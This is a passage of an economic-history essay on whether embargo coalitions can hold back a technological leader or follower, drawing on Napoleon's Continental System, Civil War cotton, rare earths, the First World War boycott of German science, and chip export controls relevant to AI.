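# Can a coalition deny a technology lead by embargo? The historical record and the case of AI

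## What does it mean to deny a technology lead by embargo?

An embargo is a ban on selling some or all goods, services or knowledge to a named target. One recurring reason governments impose embargoes is to weaken a rival's industry or technology. Napoleon closed the ports of continental Europe to Britain, then the leading industrial economy. Between 1949 and 1994 the United States and its allies withheld advanced equipment from the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Since 2022 the United States and several allies have restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. Those chips supply the processing power for training artificial intelligence (AI) models, so the restrictions could affect who leads in AI.

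Most modern technology embargoes work through export controls, which require firms to get a government licence before selling listed items abroad. When officials refuse the licences, the controls amount to a narrow embargo. Many of the listed items are dual-use, which the U.S. Code (2021) defines as having civilian applications as well as military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law-enforcement ones. A government can rarely cut off military buyers of such items without also hurting civilian buyers.

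### A lead measured in years

A technology lead is how far one party is ahead of another. It is easiest to measure as the time the follower would need to reach the leader's current level, because time allows comparison across technologies with different units, such as transistor density and tractor numbers. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) applied a measure of this kind to ten technologies in 185 countries. It calculated how many years before a given date the United States had used a technology as intensively as another country did on that date. For example, Spain had about as many personal computers per head in 2002 as the United States had in 1989, so its lag was 13 years. The method needs a long historical series only for the leader, which helps with old cases.

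This backward-looking measure gives the calendar lag, which may be quite different from the time a follower will need to cover the same ground. By income per head, Ireland was 56 years behind the United States in 1950 and 13 years behind in 2000, so it achieved in 50 years the growth that had taken the United States 93. Catching up can also take longer than the lag. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival AI programmes in which a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a leader that stops. Most of that follower's progress comes from diffusion, the spread of a technology from its originator to others by trade, copying, hiring or theft, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Gan's inputs are scenario assumptions, not measurements, but the distinction between lag and catch-up time matters for any claim that someone is "a year ahead".

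*How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, puts the average adoption lag at 41 years across 31 technologies and 139 countries, and finds that lags have declined. A two-year delay from an embargo would be about 5% of that average, but four times Gan's six months.

An embargo can keep its target from ever reaching a level of technology, or it can only delay the target in getting there. Whether the embargo succeeded can depend on which of these is being judged. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, concludes that CoCom clearly failed if its goal was to stop the Soviet Union from being a military peer, but finds the answer less clear-cut if the goal was to preserve a Western lead.

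A leader that keeps advancing can settle for delaying a follower, because by the time the follower has one generation of a technology, the leader has the next. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead", but should now keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. Neither aim requires denial in the strict sense. Denial matters more when the follower only has to cross a single threshold, such as building a first nuclear weapon.

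### Who withholds, and what

A withholding coalition is a group of parties that agree not to supply a target. The leader and its allies can form one to hold followers back, as American policy aimed to do in the Cold War. According to *Strategic Trade Controls and Emerging Tech* (2023), from CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, its main objective was to maximise the military, economic and technological power of the United States and its allies relative to that of the communist countries. Followers can also form a coalition against the leader, as when Napoleon's embargo lined up the continent against Britain.

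Economic size alone could favour either side of an embargo. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay, discusses a future in which advanced AI makes larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. But the United States and its allies together produce more than half, so they could outgrow the rest in the same way.

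The two sides can withhold different things, though. A leader's coalition can refuse to sell the technology itself, while followers, who lack the best version of it, can only withhold its inputs or the money that pays for it. Their best hope is a chokepoint, an input that very few suppliers make and that the target cannot soon replace. In Forethought's example, the US would have to rediscover everything the Dutch machine maker ASML knows before it could produce more chips. Followers can also form a sharing coalition, in which they pool research or resources to match or overtake the leader. This requires more of the members than a joint refusal to sell, since each must give the others something valuable.

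Goods and machines are the most familiar things to withhold, and the easiest to list and check at a border. Knowledge is harder to control. The Bucy Report of 1976, which the US Defense Department used to develop its list of critical technologies, argued that technology is the know-how for designing and making a product, and that controls should apply to that know-how. Much of it is tacit, meaning that it is hard to write down and people learn it by working with those who have it.

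The third thing a coalition can withhold is people, by restricting emigration or keeping specialists at home. *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts that the second Trump administration negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to stop staff of Tokyo Electron and ASML from servicing their companies' machines in Chinese plants. The fourth is its market. A refusal to buy is usually called a boycott, but it belongs on this list because sales pay for the next round of research. American measures against the Chinese telecoms firm Huawei aimed in part to keep its equipment out of 5G networks around the world.

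How much an embargo hurts its target depends partly on absorption, the ability of an economy to use acquired technology and improve on it. An economy that absorbs technology poorly can fall behind even when smugglers get the machines through, and observers may then credit the embargo with a gap it did little to create.

### Changing conduct and slowing technology

Governments also use embargoes to make another government do something, such as free prisoners, withdraw troops or give up a weapons programme. The literature on sanctions is mostly about such cases, and its results do not transfer easily to embargoes meant to deny technology. The U.S. Code lists controls on items that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential separately from controls that further American foreign policy. Ellings's book on the postwar period likewise gives the strategic embargo against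 communist countries its own case study, apart from economic sanctions in general.

A sanction against conduct can end when the target concedes and the sender lifts it. If the threat alone is enough, the sender never has to impose it. An embargo against a technology offers no such way out, because no concession short of giving up the technology would satisfy the sender, so the target's sensible response is to find substitutes. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, treats these regimes as continuing contests in which both sides adapt. Success then depends on how far the embargo holds the target back and for how long.

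The well-known success rates for sanctions are of little help in judging a technology embargo. Baldwin's *The Sanctions Debate and the Logic of Choice* cites one estimate of 35 percent and another, by the political scientist Robert Pape, of less than 5 percent. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that some studies claim success where others find failure, even for the same episodes. The Adam Smith Institute's *What Makes Sanctions Effective?* observes that much of this research assumes the sole purpose of sanctions is to change the target's policy. But sanctions can also aim at constraint, which means reducing what the target is able to do. A technology embargo is a case of constraint, and it can work even if the target's policy does not change.

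### Two tests

The success of a technology embargo depends mostly on whether the coalition holds together and whether the embargo slows the target more than it slows the coalition.

A coalition holds if enough suppliers refuse to sell for long enough to keep the target from buying elsewhere. Formal membership is weak evidence of this, because a single large supplier outside the coalition, or heavy trade through third countries, can undo everyone else's refusal.

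The comparison of speeds matters because refusing to sell is costly. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how refusing to sell chips makes American firms lose market share in China, and with it revenue they need for the next generation of technology. An embargo that slowed both sides equally would leave everyone poorer without changing the lead. The two tests also interact, since coalition members with heavy losses have the most reason to leave.

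Baldwin makes a similar separation for sanctions in general, treating the costs to the user and the costs to the target as distinct dimensions of success, alongside effectiveness and the stakes on each side. He borrows an example from the strategist Thomas Schelling, in which an enemy buys a bullet and the intended victim buys a bulletproof vest. The enemy wasted his money if the vest was cheap, but if it was expensive, the bullet harmed the victim without hitting him. Similarly, a target that replaces an embargoed machine with its own has escaped the embargo, but it has used engineers and money that could have helped it move ahead.

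An embargo that passes both tests is not necessarily the best choice. Baldwin insists on comparing it with the alternatives, and the obvious one here is to put the same effort into one's own research.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a coalition of followers embargoes a leader that is one year ahead, where a year means a year's progress at normal speed. Both sides would normally move at the same speed, but the embargo slows the leader to 0.80 of normal speed and the coalition to 0.95. The lead then shrinks by 0.15 years each year, so after *t* years it is 1 − 0.15*t*, and it disappears after about 6.7 years.

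Now suppose that the leader finds substitutes after three years, when its lead has shrunk to 0.55 years, and returns to full speed. The lead then grows again by 0.05 years per year, even if the coalition keeps the embargo in place and continues to pay for it.

| Years since the embargo began | Lead if the embargo keeps its effect | Lead if substitutes arrive after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
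| 3 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 6.7 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 12 | coalition 0.80 ahead | 1.00 |

After twelve years, the embargo with substitutes has had no lasting effect, though the leader's margin was smaller during those years than it would otherwise have been. The coalition would have had to cut the leader's speed to about 0.62 to close the whole gap before the substitutes arrived.

The same figures also describe the reverse case, in which a leader's coalition embargoes a follower. The lead widens from 1.00 to 1.45 years over three years. If the follower then finds substitutes, the lead shrinks by 0.05 years a year for as long as the embargo also hurts the leader. The key quantity in both cases is how long the target takes to find substitutes.

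The straight-line sum leaves out copying, which makes a large difference when the coalition consists of followers. Gan shows that a follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, because the follower's gains from copying fall to zero as the gap closes. Suppose that four fifths of the coalition's normal progress came from copying the leader, close to the 81 percent that Gan's model implies for its AI follower at the start. Slowed by the same 5 percent, the coalition would advance at 0.19 through its own research, plus 0.76 times the gap. That total equals the leader's 0.80 when the gap is about 0.8 years, so the gap would stop shrinking at that point. The embargo would shorten the lead by a little over two months, and even this assumes that the coalition can keep copying a country it has stopped trading with.

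Even a leader that stops completely can regain its lead. In one of Gan's runs, the leader pauses for 36 months under a treaty while its rival secretly carries on. The rival overtakes it, but the leader still reaches the model's end point first, in month 39.6. However, Gan's leader keeps accumulating chips during the pause, an advantage that a chip embargo would remove.

### What the historical cases can supply

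The historical record can show when a coalition formed, who broke ranks, and roughly when the target began making the embargoed technology itself. Trade figures give some idea of what sellers lost. Estimates of the lead itself are only occasional. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort and so had an interest in the answer, judged that controls on Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, which is a wide range.

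Speeds are much harder to estimate. Nobody observes how fast the target would have moved without the embargo, so no archive contains a direct equivalent of the 0.80 in the example. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* makes this point about China's rise in solar power and electric cars, and warns against using such anecdotes to infer what controls would have changed. Rapid progress under an embargo is therefore weak evidence that the embargo caused it, and slow progress is weak evidence that the embargo worked. Researchers can make better estimates where an embargo hit some industries or regions but spared similar ones. The coalition's own slowdown is the hardest figure to estimate, because a loss of 5 percent is difficult to distinguish from ordinary business fluctuations.

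## How does cutting trade slow innovation, and when does it speed it up?

An embargo can slow its target's research by depriving firms of inputs, customers and contact with foreign engineers. It can also speed that research up, because it removes foreign competitors and gives the firms a strong reason to work on whatever has become scarce. The leader's 20 percent slowdown in the worked example is therefore a net figure, and under some conditions the net effect could be a speedup.

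### How an embargo slows its target

The quickest damage comes from lost inputs. When the American Civil War cut Britain off from most of its cotton, output in the British cotton industry fell by as much as half, according to *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon 2014), and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or went on short time. Inputs also affect productivity. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2014) cites work by the economists Amiti and Konings on Indonesian manufacturers, whose productivity rose at least twice as much from better access to imported inputs as from tougher competition with imports. Indonesia was opening to trade, so the result applies to embargoes only if closing to trade has the opposite effect.

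Losing export markets also slows innovation, but more gradually. Developing a product costs the same however many units a firm later sells, so a firm with fewer potential customers has less reason to do the research. Hanlon cites two studies of the pharmaceutical industry, by Finkelstein and by Acemoglu and Linn, in which shifts in demand changed how much firms innovated. This mostly happens when a coalition refuses to buy from its target. Refusing to sell may even enlarge the home market for the target's own firms. In Napoleon's time, Britain was very exposed to a refusal to buy because it exported more than half of its cotton output, and 86 percent of its yarn exports went to Europe.

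The target also gets fewer ideas from abroad, and less of the tacit knowledge that foreign specialists bring. French manufacturers had blueprints of the British spinning machines before the Napoleonic Wars, but still relied on British engineers to build the mills and train the workers. Juhász describes a Toulouse entrepreneur who recruited 12 engineers from Britain for a single mill, four of whom were later hired away by firms in Aix and the Gironde. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies, an early type of spinning machine, and Britain had about 18,000. These accounts show that France depended on British know-how, but not how much losing contact would slow a country down.

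### Shelter from better foreign goods

An embargo can help an industry that is still learning. Suppose that French spinners improve with practice and learn partly from each other, but none can yet match the price of British yarn under open trade. Few firms start, so little learning happens. A few years without British yarn could let more firms start and learn. Economists call this the infant industry argument. It is hard to test because governments usually protect a whole country at once, which leaves nothing to compare it with.

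Napoleon's blockade of British goods happened to allow a comparison between French regions, because it worked much better in northern Europe than in the south. British yarn had to take long detours to reach northern France, while the routes into southern France changed little. Juhász reconstructed these routes from the shipping newspaper *Lloyd's List* and calculated the shortest route from London to each French department (an administrative district) before and during the wars, counting one kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. On this measure, the average department's distance from London rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. She then used handwritten industrial surveys from 88 departments to check whether mechanised spinning grew more between 1803 and 1812 where this distance had risen most.

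During the Napoleonic blockade, cotton-spinning capacity in the French Empire grew from 380,000 spindles to about 1.4 million, and the largest spinning departments shifted from around Lyon to along the Channel. Moving a department from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the increase in trading distance from Britain predicts extra capacity about equal to what the average department had in 1812. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain and had no new machines to adopt, show no such pattern, so a general boom in the north is an unlikely explanation. The price of raw cotton rose by similar amounts across the Empire, which lets Juhász separate the effect of losing British competitors from the effect of losing inputs.

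The advantage lasted for decades. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade led to two or three extra spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. French spinning as a whole grew by similar multiples, so the sheltered departments roughly kept the share they had gained during the war. Juhász's final version, published in 2018, also reports higher industrial value added per head there up to the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later.

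The long-run estimates are less secure than the wartime ones. In Juhász's long-run samples, the change in distance is a fairly weak predictor of 1812 capacity. This can bias such estimates, though she argues that it does not here. Her productivity estimate also changed a lot between drafts. In the 2014 draft, she estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in 1812 capacity raised firms' labour productivity in 1840 by 1.3 standard deviations, but in the 2015 draft she put the effect at only 0.2 to 0.5.

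Even if all the estimates are right, they describe the adoption of machines that British inventors had already developed. The more sheltered departments did not switch to newer types of machine any faster than the others. Their gains were also relative to other French regions, some of which shrank, so Juhász's regional comparison cannot show how much of the north's growth came at the south's expense. There is some evidence that France as a whole gained. It went from a net importer of cotton goods before the wars to a net exporter by the end of the blockade, and in 1850 France and Belgium still had more cotton spinning than other continental countries. But France also imposed tariffs after the wars, and a handful of countries is too few to separate the blockade's effect from the effects of other differences between them.

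Shelter from foreign competition can slow innovation in firms that are already close to their competitors in technology. Hanlon cites research by Bloom and colleagues which found that competition from China led European firms to upgrade their technology. An embargo would have removed that pressure.

It also matters that France, the follower, imposed the embargo. Protection from foreign competition helps whichever side makes the worse product. A follower that embargoes a leader therefore helps its own producers, while a leader's coalition that refuses to sell helps the target's producers.

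### How scarcity directs research

Scarcity changes what inventors find it profitable to work on. The standard theory comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Hanlon applies it to two kinds of cloth, one made from American cotton and the other from Indian cotton, each with its own machines. In his version a new machine design for one kind of cotton is worth

V = β · p^(1/α) · Z / r

where Z is the quantity of that cotton in use, p is the price of the cloth, r is the interest rate, and α and β are constants. If the cotton becomes scarce, Z falls, so the design has fewer users. But p rises, so each user will pay more for it. The loss of users drives inventors away from the scarce input, and the higher price attracts them to it.

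The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily buyers switch between the two inputs when their relative price changes. Inventors keep entering until both kinds of design are equally profitable. If both cost the same to develop, the long-run ratio of the two technologies is proportional to the ratio of the input quantities raised to the power σ − 1. The ratio of the input prices is proportional to the same quantity ratio raised to the power σ − 2. The table shows the effect of an embargo that halves the supply of one input relative to the other, with every ratio starting at 1.

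| σ | Relative price of the scarce input before research responds | Relative technology for the scarce input after research responds | Its relative price after research responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the scarce input and its substitute is below 1, the substitute is a poor replacement, so inventors try to make the scarce input go further. When σ is above 1, they improve the substitute instead. Above 2, they improve it so much that the scarce input ends up cheaper relative to the substitute than it was before the embargo. These results describe only how research is divided between the inputs, and the total amount of research could still fall.

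British mills had a usable substitute for American cotton. In 1860 the United States supplied 77 percent of Britain's raw cotton and India 17 percent. Indian cotton was dirtier, with shorter fibres and small seeds that clung to them, so machines built for American cotton wasted a lot of it. After the American Civil War began, mills had to use it anyway, and its share of their consumption rose from 7 percent in 1860 to 59 percent in 1862.

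In a study published in 2015, Hanlon tested whether inventors followed, using British patents from 1855 to 1876 that the Patent Office had sorted by type of machine. Three types were critical for Indian cotton: gins, which remove seeds; openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibre; and carding machines that take out dirt. He compared these with 19 other types of machine for preparing and spinning fibre. The three made up about 4 to 6 percent of such patents before the war and rose above 15 percent during it. Hanlon estimates that patenting in the three types roughly tripled relative to the others. The rise was just as large among patents whose owners later paid to renew them, so minor inventions do not explain it. For this smaller group, though, the strictest statistical test cannot rule out chance.

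The machines changed too. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, seems to have made no gins before the war, then went through four gin designs in four years. Hanlon also estimates that mills wasted 22 percent of their Indian cotton at first, but only 15.5 to 17.9 percent by 1866–68. Other cotton lost about 10 percent throughout. The new methods therefore removed between a third and a little over half of the extra waste.

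The price data fit a high elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two cottons. Indian cotton at first became cheaper relative to American cotton, as expected when its relative supply rose. Its relative price recovered from late 1862 and stayed at or above its pre-war level until 1874. An earlier estimate put σ at 1.96, and Hanlon's own attempts suggest a higher number, but neither is precise.

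The war moved inventive effort towards Indian cotton, but there is no sign that it sped up British invention more broadly. Patents for weaving and finishing did not rise, and neither did patents across all the other fields. The industry also spent the war years in a deep depression. Hanlon's comparison between types of machine identifies the change of direction well, but it is little help in judging whether British industry would have advanced faster with American cotton.

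Other crises have redirected research in a similar way. Clancy's *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* describes a jump in the share of American patent applications related to remote work during the Covid pandemic. It also describes more tentative evidence that the American economy turned away from oil after the price shocks of the 1970s.

### When there is no good substitute

Rare earths are closer to the case of σ below 1. Manufacturers use small amounts of these 17 metals in magnets, batteries, catalysts and screens for their unusual magnetic, optical and chemical properties. In 2009 China mined 98 percent of the world's supply. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72 percent, and in September it reportedly stopped all shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute. Prices rose 10-fold to 45-fold, depending on the metal. China removed the quotas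 in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. During those years, countries with more advanced manufacturers were short of an input controlled by China, a technological follower.

In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) measured how manufacturers responded. They estimated how much each industry depended on each metal, both directly and through its suppliers, and gave more weight to metals that chemists consider hard to replace. They then searched patents worldwide for mentions of rare earths and used a language model to select those that improved the use of rare earths or avoided them. If the shortage redirected research, these patents should have increased most after 2010 in the most exposed industries.

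Outside China, industries one standard deviation more exposed produced 7.4 percent more of these patents. The Korean firm Daesung Electric, for example, patented a position sensor that worked without rare-earth magnets and cited the price increase as the reason. There was no clear effect inside China, where firms could still get the metals. The comparison controls for each industry's total patenting, so a general boom in green technology is less likely to explain the result.

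More surprisingly, the exposed industries also exported more. Outside China, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with a rise of 0.35 percentage points in an industry's annual export growth after the restrictions, relative to other industries in the same country. Product-level data suggest that this came from larger quantities rather than higher prices. The effect was strong in Europe and Japan, but the estimate for the United States alone is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

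Alfaro and colleagues note that these gains are relative to less exposed industries. An economy could show all of them and still be worse off if the exposed industries took engineers and capital from the rest. To estimate the total effect, the researchers built a model of world trade. In the model, if technology is fixed, the restrictions give China large gains and cause considerable losses elsewhere. If firms can adapt, China keeps a modest gain and other countries avoid nearly all of their losses, so even in this favourable case innovation does not leave them better off. The model also implies that research in one area crowds out research in another, perhaps because the supply of researchers is limited. Unlike the patent and export results, the estimates of the total effect depend on the model.

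### What the embargo costs the other side

The revenue that sellers lose is easier to estimate than the effects on the target. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares American firms that had a Chinese customer on a US control list with firms of similar size in the same industry that had none. The best known of these lists is the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive controlled items. The researchers identified the affected firms by matching the names of 732 listed Chinese companies and institutions with data on who supplies whom.

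When the US government put a Chinese customer on an export-control list, the supplier's shares fell by 2.5 percent more than market movements would explain. The average affected supplier lost $857 million in market value, and the total loss was $130 billion. The suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment also fell relative to similar firms, and banks became less willing to lend to them. The suppliers dropped other Chinese customers too, probably because they feared those customers would pass goods on to listed firms. Over the next three years, they did not replace the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

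Whether lost sales weaken a country's technology lead depends largely on whether they reduce research, and there is less evidence for that. The $130 billion is investors' estimate of what the lost business was worth, not a measure of research cuts. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending, and they interpret this as a sign that the firms' long-term opportunities had not changed much. Their report therefore supports CSIS's claim that chip firms lose revenue, but not its claim that they do less research as a result. A government can also replace some of the lost money. The CHIPS Act of 2022 authorised $280 billion, partly for semiconductor research and manufacturing.

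Listed Chinese firms found new Chinese suppliers, however, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. Revenue that had helped pay for American research now went to American firms' competitors. A coalition that included the non-Chinese competitors would lose more sales in total but would hand less of the business to outsiders.

*US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, concludes that American pressure appears to be accelerating Chinese innovation. It draws on the New York Fed estimates and a study that found more high-quality innovation at Chinese firms after dual-use controls between 2007 and 2019. These findings do not establish that conclusion, because inventions can increase at the firms a control affects without increasing in China as a whole, and a firm can invent many substitutes while falling further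 behind the frontier.

### What decides the sign

Market size matters because inventors need enough users to repay them. Brazil and Egypt also sent Britain more cotton during the Civil War, but each had supplied only about 3 percent before it, and contemporaries thought these varieties too minor to justify much new machinery. Their prices relative to American cotton stayed low while they were plentiful, whereas the relative price of Indian cotton recovered. In France, departments near large cities expanded their spinning more during the blockade than other departments did. A small country under embargo may need a substitute badly but have too few buyers to pay for one, unless it can export or its government covers the cost.

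Acting on the incentive takes skills, as absorbing technology does. Britain had a large textile machinery industry when cotton ran short, and textile inventions made up more than 11 percent of its patents. In France, spinning grew more in departments with higher literacy and better access to universities. Juhász warns that protection can be a very blunt tool where the underlying conditions for an industry are missing.

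An input that is hard to replace attracts the most research into using less of it, but losing it also does the most damage while that research is under way. In the table, at σ = 0.5, the scarce input's relative price quadruples and remains nearly three times its old level even after inventors have responded. At σ = 2, the price rises by 41 percent and then returns to its old level. A coalition that wants to slow its target should therefore choose inputs that are hard to replace (low σ), even though these provoke the most visible burst of patents. In the case of rare earths, the target also benefited because many products needed only tiny amounts.

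The longer an embargo lasts, the better its target can usually adapt. When the American Civil War cut Britain's cotton supply, carding machines that removed dirt improved almost immediately, because mills could modify the ones they had. Patents for gins didn't peak until 1863–64, because British firms had little experience with them. New sources of supply can take even longer. The Mountain Pass rare-earth mine in California reopened only in 2015, and soon closed again when its owner went bankrupt. Firms also have to believe that the shortage will last before they invest. Many people in Britain expected the end of slavery to reduce American cotton production permanently, so new machines for Indian cotton seemed a better investment than if they had expected only a short wartime shortage. A coalition that announces a long embargo gives firms in the target country the same reason to invest.

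## Have coalitions ever embargoed the technological leader itself?

Coalitions have embargoed the technological leader at least three times. From 1806 Napoleon closed much of continental Europe to British goods, but Britain kept its lead. During and after the First World War, the Allies blockaded Germany, shut its scientists out of international conferences and seized its chemical patents. German chemical firms lost part of their lead. Since 2019 the United States and several allies have restricted Huawei, then the largest maker of telecoms equipment. Huawei lost most of its phone business for several years but remained the largest supplier of network equipment.

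### Napoleon's Continental System

Britain's lead was clearest in cotton, where it had about twenty times as many spinning jennies as France in 1790. But Napoleon mainly wanted to force Britain to make peace by ruining its trade. His embargo was therefore mostly a sanction against Britain's conduct, although he also hoped French manufacturers would take over its customers.

Napoleon had lost much of his fleet at Trafalgar in 1805 and could not stop British ships at sea, so he closed the ports they sailed to. The Berlin Decree of November 1806 declared the British Isles under blockade and banned trade in British goods. The Milan Decree of December 1807 extended the ban to neutral ships that had called at a British port or let the Royal Navy search them. Napoleon mainly denied Britain a market for its goods. Britain also bought grain and timber from the continent, but he never seriously tried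 to starve the British, and after the poor harvest of 1809 he licensed grain exports to Britain.

Most members of Napoleon's embargo on Britain joined because of French armies. Russia agreed to join in July 1807, under the Treaty of Tilsit, after losing a war to France. Portugal refused to cut all its ties with Britain, and French troops invaded it that November. Napoleon's brother Louis, whom he had made king of Holland, tolerated so much smuggling that Napoleon annexed the country in 1810. He annexed the north German coast soon afterwards for much the same reason.

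Smugglers brought British goods in through the North Sea island of Heligoland, which Britain had captured in 1807, and through the Baltic and the Mediterranean. Napoleon also undermined his own embargo. In 1810 he began to sell licences for forbidden trade and to admit colonial goods such as sugar and coffee at very high tariffs, which gave him some of the money smugglers had been making. But that autumn he also ordered his officials to burn any British manufactures they found.

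British exports dipped in 1807 and 1808, when Napoleon was closing the continent to British goods and the United States had embargoed its own foreign trade. They recovered in 1809 and 1810 to more than their 1806 level. Much of the recovery came from Latin America. The Portuguese court had fled to Brazil and opened its ports to British merchants in 1808, and Spain's revolt against Napoleon gave them better access to Spain's colonies. In 1811, the worst year of Napoleon's embargo, exports fell by about a third, and they partly recovered in 1812. Napoleon's tighter enforcement was one cause of the slump, but the United States had also stopped importing British goods again, merchants had sent South America far more than it could buy, and a credit crisis had bankrupted many firms. It is hard to say how much of the fall Napoleon caused.

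Russia had sold much of its timber, hemp and flax to Britain, and the embargo took away Russian landowners' best customer. In December 1810 the tsar put heavy tariffs on French luxuries and admitted neutral ships, many of which carried British goods. Napoleon invaded Russia in June 1812, partly to force it back into the embargo, and lost most of his army. The embargo collapsed with his empire over the next two years.

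### How much a tighter embargo could have cost Britain

*The Growing Dependence of Britain on Trade during the Industrial Revolution* (Clark, O'Rourke and Taylor, 2014) estimates what losing nearly all foreign trade would have cost Britain in the 1760s and in the 1850s. The paper fits a model with eight sectors and three regions (Britain, North America with the Caribbean, and the rest of the world) to each decade's production and trade. It then cuts the land, labour and capital of one or both foreign regions to a twentieth of their actual size, which leaves Britain almost nobody to trade with there.

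| Trading partners removed | Loss of British welfare in the 1760s | Loss of British welfare in the 1850s |
|---|---|---|
| North America and the Caribbean | under 2% | 1.6–3.6% |
| Rest of the world | 1.7% | over 10% |
| Both | under 4% | over 27% |

In the 1850s, losing both regions would have done about twice as much damage as the two separate losses combined, because each region could partly replace the other as a customer and supplier. A coalition that leaves out one large trading partner may therefore do less than half the damage of a complete embargo. Napoleon's embargo left out most of the world beyond Europe.

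Clark and colleagues also ask why Britain became more dependent on trade. When they give the economy of the 1760s the productivity of the 1850s, the cost of losing all trade rises from 3.3 percent to 9.4 percent. If productivity grows by the same average amount but evenly across sectors, the cost hardly changes. Britain had pulled furthest ahead in cotton, and by the 1850s it exported about 60 percent of its cotton output. Growth in population and capital mattered even more, because a crowded Britain had to export manufactures to pay for its food. A leader that is far ahead in a few export industries is therefore more exposed to a boycott than one that is moderately ahead in everything.

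The losses would also have fallen unevenly. In the 1850s, without trade with the rest of the world, real wages and profits in Britain would have dropped by more than a fifth while land rents more than doubled, because Britain would have had to grow food it used to import. Landowners dominated Parliament in Napoleon's time, so if the effects were similar then, the people best placed to end the war had the least to lose from the embargo.

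There is no estimate for 1806–14. Britain's dependence in those years presumably lay between its levels at the two dates, and it lost only part of its trade, so 27 percent is far too high for the actual embargo. The 1850s result also depends on how easily buyers can switch between British and foreign goods in the large residual sector that includes services. If switching is very easy, the loss falls to 6.7 percent, though Clark and colleagues dismiss this case because most of that sector's output was not traded. More importantly for the question of a lead, their model holds technology fixed, so it measures the loss in living standards but not whether British firms would have invented less.

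Britain's lead in cotton survived the embargo, even though French spinning grew during the war. Cotton had the fastest productivity growth of any sector in the model between the 1760s and the 1850s, and by the 1850s Britain exported large amounts of cotton cloth to both other regions. The embargo may have slowed British firms somewhat, but any effect was too small or too brief for continental producers to catch up.

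### The break with German science

Before the First World War, German scientists received more than 40 percent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, compared with 20 percent for British and 15 percent for French scientists. German firms made most of the world's synthetic dyes and received 70 percent of the American patents for synthetic organic compounds granted between 1900 and 1910.

The British naval blockade began in 1914 and cut these firms off from most of their overseas customers. It also stopped shipments of Chilean nitrate, which Germany needed for fertiliser and explosives. In 1913 the chemical company BASF had opened a plant that used the Haber-Bosch process to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and the German government now paid for a huge expansion. The blockade therefore increased Germany's lead in making nitrogen compounds, but it helped Germany's rivals in dyes,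 because British and American textile mills could no longer get German supplies and local firms had a reason to start producing them.

Contact between scientists broke down at the same time. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto supporting Germany's military actions. Many Allied scientists did not forgive them. After the war, more than 200 scientists from 12 Allied countries founded the International Research Council, which excluded Germany and its wartime partners. Unlike Napoleon's allies, most of the founding members wanted the boycott. Scientists from neutral countries were less keen. In 1922 they proposed inviting the excluded countries, but the Allied majority voted the proposal down.

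*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) shows how much contact was lost, using the stamps that Harvard's librarians put on journals when they arrived. A leading German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and still about 100 days between 1921 and 1923. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 at worst. The ban kept German scientists out of every large international conference in 1919 and still applied to about half of these conferences in 1925. The International Congress of Mathematicians had 70 German delegates in 1912, none in 1920 or 1924, and 106 in 1928.

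The boycott weakened over time. Scientists in neutral countries kept citing foreign work as much as before, so knowledge could still travel through them. The organisers of the Solvay Conferences, small meetings of the best physicists, made an exception for Albert Einstein, but he declined in 1924 because they had invited none of his German colleagues. The International Research Council ended the boycott in June 1926. By then the German academies were offended enough to refuse its invitation to join.

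To measure the loss of knowledge, Iaria and colleagues compared citations in papers from 160 leading journals between 1905 and 1930. After 1914, the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent relative to citations to work from the author's own country. Scientists did not cite fewer enemy papers from before the war, which suggests that they didn't know about the recent work, rather than refusing to cite it out of hostility.

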